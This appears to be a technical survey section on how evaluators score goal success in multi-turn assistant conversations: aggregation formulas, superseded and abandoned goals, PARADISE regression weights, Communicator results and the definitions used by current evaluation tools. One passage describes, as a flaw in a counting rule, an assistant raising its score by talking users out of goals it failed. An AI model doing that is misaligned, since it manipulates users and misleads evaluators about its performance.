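Suppose an evaluator has N conversations. Conversation i has nᵢ goals, and the assistant achieves sᵢ of them. For goal g, x_g is 1 if the assistant achieves it and 0 if not, and w_g is the weight the evaluator gives it.

| Rule | Formula | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | (1/N) · Σᵢ 𝟙[sᵢ = nᵢ] | Share of users who got everything |
| Average share per conversation | (1/N) · Σᵢ (sᵢ / nᵢ) | How much of what they wanted a typical user got |
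| Pooled share | Σᵢ sᵢ / Σᵢ nᵢ | Share of all requests that the assistant fulfilled |
| Weighted sum | Σ_g w_g · x_g / Σ_g w_g | Share of the total value that the assistant delivered |
| Last goal only | (1/N) · Σᵢ x_last(i) | Share of users whose last request succeeded |

An all-or-nothing score makes sense when a partial result is of little use, such as when a user missing one booking still has to phone the company. *MAC* (2025), which describes a system of several AI agents that asks users clarifying questions, applies this rule to the details of a goal. A conversation succeeds only if the assistant meets every constraint, including the number of people in a booking, which the usual MultiWOZ Success rate ignores. But an all-or-nothing score falls as users ask for more. If an assistant achieves 90% of goals and its failures are random, it would complete 90% of one-goal conversations but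 only 66% of those with four goals.

The average share per conversation gives partial credit and counts every conversation equally, which suits a company that cares equally about each customer. The pooled share counts every goal equally, so a user with four goals has four times as much influence on the score as a user with one. It suits an operator who wants to know how many requests the assistant can handle. The two rules give the same result when every conversation has the same number of goals, as in *ToolTurns*. Gholami and colleagues use the pooled share as their main figure in that paper and also report the all-or-nothing rate.

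A weighted sum lets some goals count more than others. Evaluators also use it to combine goals with other things, as *AgentChangeBench* does with facts, actions and assertions. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) adds the share of targets completed to scores for several other dimensions, so high scores on those dimensions can make up for a missed target, such as a destination.

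The simplest rule is to score only the last goal to come up, which isn't quite the same as scoring against the final goal. If the restaurant user had kept the taxi, the final goal would have included both the table and the taxi, but the last goal to come up would have been the taxi alone.

Evaluators face the same choice within a single goal, because a goal can take several turns. Piskala and colleagues fail a goal if any of its turns fails, but they also mention giving partial credit for the successful turns or judging the goal by its last turn alone. If a user gets a wrong answer to a question, then rephrases the question and gets the right answer, the goal scores 0 under their rule, 1/2 with partial credit and 1 if only the last turn counts.

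### How the rule can change the winner

Assistants A and B each hold the same three conversations. The first two users have one goal each, and the third has four.

| | First conversation (1 goal) | Second conversation (1 goal) | Third conversation (4 goals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals A achieves | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Goals B achieves | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The rules give these results:

| Rule | Assistant A | Assistant B | Leader |
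|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled share | 3/6 = 50% | 5/6 = 83% | B |
| Average share per conversation | (1 + 1 + 1/4)/3 = 75% | (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 67% | A |
| All-or-nothing | 2/3 = 67% | 2/3 = 67% | Tie |
| Last goal only | 67% or 100% | 67% | A or tie |

B leads by 33 points on the pooled share because the third conversation contains four of the six goals. When each conversation counts equally, that conversation makes up only a third of the score. A then leads because, although each assistant fully satisfied two users, A's remaining user achieved one goal out of four and B's achieved none. All-or-nothing scoring gives no credit for that one goal, so the assistants tie. If only the last goal in each conversation counts, the result depends on whether the one goal A achieved in the third conversation was the last.

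Weights can also reverse the pooled result. Suppose the first user wanted to book a flight and the other five goals were short questions. If the flight counts as much as four questions, A scores 6/9 (67%) and B scores 5/9 (56%). The two tie if the flight counts as much as three questions.

### Counting superseded and abandoned goals

These calculations assume that everyone agrees on the number of goals. In the restaurant conversation, the user revised the booking request twice and dropped a taxi request, and the assistant booked the table the user finally wanted. An evaluator could count the goals in this conversation in at least three ways.

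| Goals counted | Score | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The final table | 1 of 1 | The assistant no longer owes the user something the user has dropped |
| The final table and the taxi | 1 of 2 | A request succeeds only if the user gets what they asked for |
| All three versions of the table, and the taxi | 1 of 4 | Each version of a goal is a separate request, which fails if another replaces it |

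The 1-of-1 count fits this user, who decided against the taxi after hearing a truthful fare. But it also lets an assistant raise its score by talking users out of goals it hasn't met. Suppose ten users each want a table and a taxi, and an assistant books all ten tables but only five taxis. If the other five users still want taxis, the pooled share is 15 of 20, or 75%. If the assistant talks them out of wanting one, the pooled share is 15 of 15, or 100%.

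Counting every abandoned goal as a failure removes this incentive but penalizes the assistant for giving useful information. If a user asks about three hotels and chooses one, the other two might count as failures. Counting the quoted fare as a success would instead make the restaurant score 2 of 2.

The 1-of-4 count is hard to defend as a measure of success. An assistant can't book a table for four and a table for five when the user wants only one table, so even a perfect assistant would score at most 1 of 3 on the table alone. If a user revises a goal r times, the assistant can score at most 1/(r + 1) on that goal. An evaluator can arrive at this count by accident, by asking a language model to list every intention in a transcript without telling it how to treat revisions.

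The count also affects how much the conversation influences the overall score. Suppose an evaluator adds nine other conversations, each with one goal that the assistant achieved.

| Count for the restaurant conversation | Pooled share | Average share per conversation | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 of 2 | 91% | 95% | 90% |
| 1 of 4 | 77% | 92.5% | 90% |

The pooled share is the most sensitive because each extra goal lowers the conversation's score and gives that conversation more weight. One indecisive user can take 23 points off the score of an assistant that did nothing wrong. The all-or-nothing score is the same for the last two counts because one failed goal fails the whole conversation.

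If the annotators recorded why the user abandoned each goal, the evaluator can count an abandonment as a failure only when the assistant caused it. Where the reason is unclear, it is more honest to calculate the score twice, once counting those abandonments as failures and once not, and publish the range.

### Learning weights from user satisfaction

In *PARADISE*, Walker and colleagues let users' opinions decide how much task success should count compared with the effort of a conversation. Their performance function is

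Performance = α · N(κ) − Σᵢ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Here κ is task success, measured as agreement with the scenario key, and each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances. The weights are α and wᵢ. The function N puts the measurements on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. For example, if conversations average 38.6 utterances with a standard deviation of 18.9, a conversation of 23 utterances gets (23 − 38.6)/18.9 = −0.83.

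The evaluator asks users to rate their satisfaction after each conversation, then uses linear regression to find the weights that best predict those ratings from task success and the costs. The evaluator drops any factor that makes no significant difference and runs the regression again. After that, the formula can predict satisfaction without further surveys.

Walker and colleagues illustrate this with 16 invented conversations, eight with a train timetable system that confirms each detail separately and eight with one that confirms details in passing. The regression gives

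Performance = 0.40 · N(κ) − 0.78 · N(repairs)

where repairs are utterances spent correcting a misunderstanding. The total number of utterances drops out because it rises and falls almost exactly with the number of repairs (the correlation is 0.91).

| Average per conversation | Confirms separately | Confirms in passing |
|---|---|---|
| Task success (κ) | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Repair utterances | 27 | 10.1 |
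| User satisfaction | 2 | 3.5 |
| Performance | −0.44 | 0.44 |

The system that got more details right scores lower because its users spent so many turns on corrections. The difference falls just short of statistical significance (p < .07). The formula explains 92% of the variation in satisfaction, much more than in the later Communicator evaluations with real callers.

These weights balance success against effort. They don't show whether a hotel matters more than a rental car, since every slot counts equally towards κ. An evaluator could try to find out by entering each kind of goal's outcome into the regression as a separate factor. That requires many conversations with the same kinds of goal, which a travel line has but a general assistant probably doesn't. This method also treats satisfaction as a measure of importance. A user may be delighted with a restaurant tip and only mildly pleased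 with a correct flight, even though losing the flight would bother them far more. Walker and colleagues warn against assuming that weights from one system or task will hold for another.

The method does have a useful way of dividing effort between goals. When an utterance serves several slots, an equal share of it counts towards each. In the restaurant conversation, the user's last message drops the taxi and asks for the table, so half of that turn would count towards each goal. Walker and colleagues also use the weights to score parts of a conversation separately, so an evaluator could compare performance before and after a change of goal. This assumes that the same factors predict satisfaction with a whole conversation and with part of one, which they recommend testing.

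### The Communicator's three levels

Evaluators can also set weights by deciding in advance which goals matter most. For the 2001 Communicator evaluation, *DARPA Communicator*, by Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues, describes a three-level score based on what callers said they had needed and completed.

| Score | What the caller completed | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 18.6% |
| 1 | The flight itinerary only | 55.9% |
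| 2 | The flight itinerary and any car and hotel arrangements | 25.5% |

The scale makes the flight the main goal. It has no level for a hotel without a flight, which is sensible because few travellers would want a room in a city they can't reach.

Successful flight-only trips seem to have scored 1, although the word "any" suggests they would score 2. Two of the eight systems had no car or hotel functions, and none of their calls scored 2, even though callers needed a car or hotel for only 210 of the 694 real trips in the evaluation. If successful flight-only trips did score 1, then a 1 could mean either that the caller got everything or that the system failed to book the hotel.

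Walker and colleagues applied the *PARADISE* method to data from 2000 and 2001 and found that the link between completion and satisfaction was weaker in 2001. The weight for completion in the 2000 model is slightly lower than the 0.45 in their earlier analysis of the same calls.

| Factor | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Length of the call | −0.15 | −0.44 |
| Length of the system's turns | 0.14 | 0.41 |
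| Speech recognition | 0.21 (accuracy) | −0.17 (errors) |
| Variation in satisfaction explained | 38% | 27% |

Completion was the strongest predictor in 2000 but only the third strongest in 2001. Walker and colleagues attribute the poorer overall fit to greater variety: the 2001 tasks differed more in difficulty, there were two groups of users, and each person used one system for months instead of trying all of them within days.

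The length of the system's turns may also have taken some of completion's weight. Callers preferred systems that talked more, but Walker and colleagues suspect that the longest turns were those in which a system gave instructions or read out an itinerary, which would make long turns partly a sign of success. When they removed turn length, completion became the most important predictor, although the model explained only 19% of the variation.

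The two years also measured completion differently. In 2000, annotators compared each call with the assigned trip, while the 2001 score came from callers' own reports. If both satisfied travellers who wanted only a flight and people who still had no hotel received a score of 1, that alone would have weakened the link. As in Möller's study, satisfied callers may also have been more willing to report success.

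### Goals that depend on each other

Adding up the scores for each goal assumes that the value of one goal doesn't depend on the others. Walker and colleagues make a similar assumption when they add task success and costs in *PARADISE*, and they note that new data might require terms for interactions between factors.

A restaurant table and a taxi to reach it clearly interact. If an assistant achieves only one of the two, the share of goals is 1/2 whichever one it is. But a user with a table and no taxi can take the bus, while a user with a taxi and no table will pay to reach a restaurant that can't seat them. An evaluator can handle this by giving each combination its own value:

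| What the assistant books | Share of goals | A value that reflects the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Table and taxi | 1 | 1 |
| Table only | 1/2 | 0.8 |
| Taxi only | 1/2 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The 0.8 is a judgment, and another evaluator might choose 0.6. Five goals would give 32 combinations, so this method is practical only for short lists.

One goal can also be a precondition for another. Suppose ten bank customers each have to prove their identity before making two further requests. An assistant fails to identify two of them and does everything else correctly. The pooled share is 24 of 30, or 80%, because each failed identity check counts as three failures. If the evaluator counts only goals the assistant had a chance to achieve, the result is 24 of 26, or 92%. The 80% figure better reflects what customers got, but the 92% figure is more useful for finding the fault, especially together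 with the separate results for identification (8 of 10) and the later requests (16 of 16).

The second calculation can mislead when the customers with whom the first step fails differ from one assistant to another. An assistant that can't identify anyone with a complicated account will face only easy requests afterwards, so it will seem better at handling requests than it is.

Even goals with no practical connection can succeed or fail together because some conversations are harder than others. If an assistant achieves 90% of all goals in conversations with four goals each, it completes 60% of the conversations when every failure is in a different one, and 90% when it fails all four goals in each conversation it doesn't complete. Two assistants that achieve this same share of goals can therefore differ by up to 30 points on an all-or-nothing score.

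### What current evaluation tools count

Developers often take their definition of success from a software tool. Several of these tools score a whole session (one complete conversation), but they differ in which goals they include.

Some evaluators use an all-or-nothing rule. GoalSuccessRateEvaluator, part of the Strands Agents toolkit for building and testing AI agents, infers the user's goals and returns 1 only if the agent achieved all of them. In one example from the documentation, the user asks to book a flight, and the agent lists the available flights and asks whether to book one. The agent scores 0 because it hasn't booked a flight, although the user might have wanted a chance to choose. The documentation calls this treatment of partial success "by design" and recommends a separate helpfulness score for partial credit. Developers can also write their own success criteria for each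 test.

Arize also requires every request to be complete, but it counts only requests that are still active, so a taxi request the user had dropped wouldn't count. Its evaluator doesn't check whether answers are correct, so a factually wrong answer can still be complete. MLflow checks whether the agent addressed all requests by the end of the conversation, which may be easier than fulfilling them.

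DeepEval instead divides the number of satisfied intentions by the total number in the conversation. Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, explains that a language model first extracts the distinct intentions from all the turns and then checks whether each was satisfied. The model that judges success therefore also determines how many goals are counted.

The testing platform Galtea gives a single pass or fail for the user's primary goal and fails any conversation that the user abandoned. An older version of the metric, in Galtea's *Conversational Completeness*, inferred the goal from the early part of the conversation, which is close to scoring against the opening request. A developer who compared scores from the two versions might therefore mistake the effect of the new definition for an improvement in the assistant.

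Tools for running customer-service chatbots tend to count events. AWS's *AnalyticsIntentMetric*, from the documentation for its chatbot service Amazon Lex, has separate counts for intents that succeeded, failed or were dropped by the user, and for switches to a different intent. *AnalyticsSessionMetric* counts whole sessions that succeeded, failed or were dropped, but doesn't count switches. Nuance's *Performance By Final Intent* groups conversations by the last thing the user wanted, which hides any earlier goal.

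Applied to the restaurant conversation, these definitions would probably give the following results.

| Tool | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strands Agents | 1 or 0 | Depends on whether the judge counts the taxi as a goal |
| Arize | Complete | The taxi request is no longer active |
| MLflow | Yes | The assistant addressed the taxi request by quoting a fare |
| DeepEval | 1/1, 1/2 or 1/4 | Depends on which intentions the model extracts |
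| Galtea, current version | 1 | The table is the primary goal |
| Galtea, older version | 0 | The booking doesn't match the first request |
| AWS, by intent | Table succeeded, taxi dropped | Each intent has its own outcome |
| Nuance | Listed under table bookings | The table is the final intent |

These tools also differ in how they score users who stop replying. LivePerson, which makes customer-service software, counts them as drop-offs even if the last answer met their need. An article on the community site of ServiceNow, another software company, describes nearly the opposite rule. A conversation counts as complete if the user closes the chat window or doesn't reply to "Anything else?", and a complete conversation counts as a success if it wasn't transferred to a human and didn't get a bad survey rating. A user who closed the window in frustration without filling in the survey could therefore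 count as a success.

### What to report beside the score

The Communicator results show how much an average can leave out. The table gives the shares for two of the eight systems and the average scores calculated from those shares.

| System | Nothing completed | Flight only | Flight, car and hotel | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.0% | 89.0% | 0% | 0.89 |
| 9 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% | 0.90 |

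The averages are nearly equal, and Walker and colleagues found no significant difference in completion between the two systems. But callers to system 9 were more than three times as likely to end up with nothing, and callers to system 5 could not book a hotel. A traveller who needed only a flight would be much better off with system 5.

Publishing the share of conversations at each level would reveal this. When the number of goals varies, an evaluator can similarly report success separately for conversations with one goal, two goals and so on. In the example with assistants A and B, A achieved the goal in both one-goal conversations but only one of the four goals in the longer conversation. B achieved the goal in one of the two one-goal conversations and all four goals in the longer one. These figures show why the rules disagree, and a developer can use them to choose an assistant for users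 who mostly ask for one thing.

The evaluator should also publish the number of goals in the calculation and the number that users revised or abandoned. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a score rose because the assistant improved or because the evaluator stopped counting abandoned goals. When a language model counts the goals, readers should be able to check its list of them. Arize's evaluator includes such a list in its explanation.

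An average score should be reported with the number of conversations that received no score. In example output from an evaluation service, AWS shows an average goal success rate of 0.72 for 47 sessions, with three more that failed and received no score. If each scored session got either 0 or 1, 34 succeeded. Counting the three unscored sessions as unsuccessful would lower the rate to 0.68.

If each test is run several times, the results of those runs must also be combined. *MAC* gives both the average success rate over five runs and the highest of the five. The average is fairer for comparing systems, because the highest benefits from luck and tends to rise with the number of runs. For reliability, pass^k is more informative than either.

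Margins of error can be too small if the evaluator treats every goal as a separate piece of evidence. With N conversations of m goals each, and a correlation of ρ between the outcomes of goals in the same conversation, the goals carry about as much information as

N · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. For 100 conversations with four goals each and a correlation of 0.5, that is 400/2.5, or 160. Calculating the margin as if there were 400 independent goals would make it about a third too narrow (37%), enough to turn a chance difference between two assistants into an apparently significant one.
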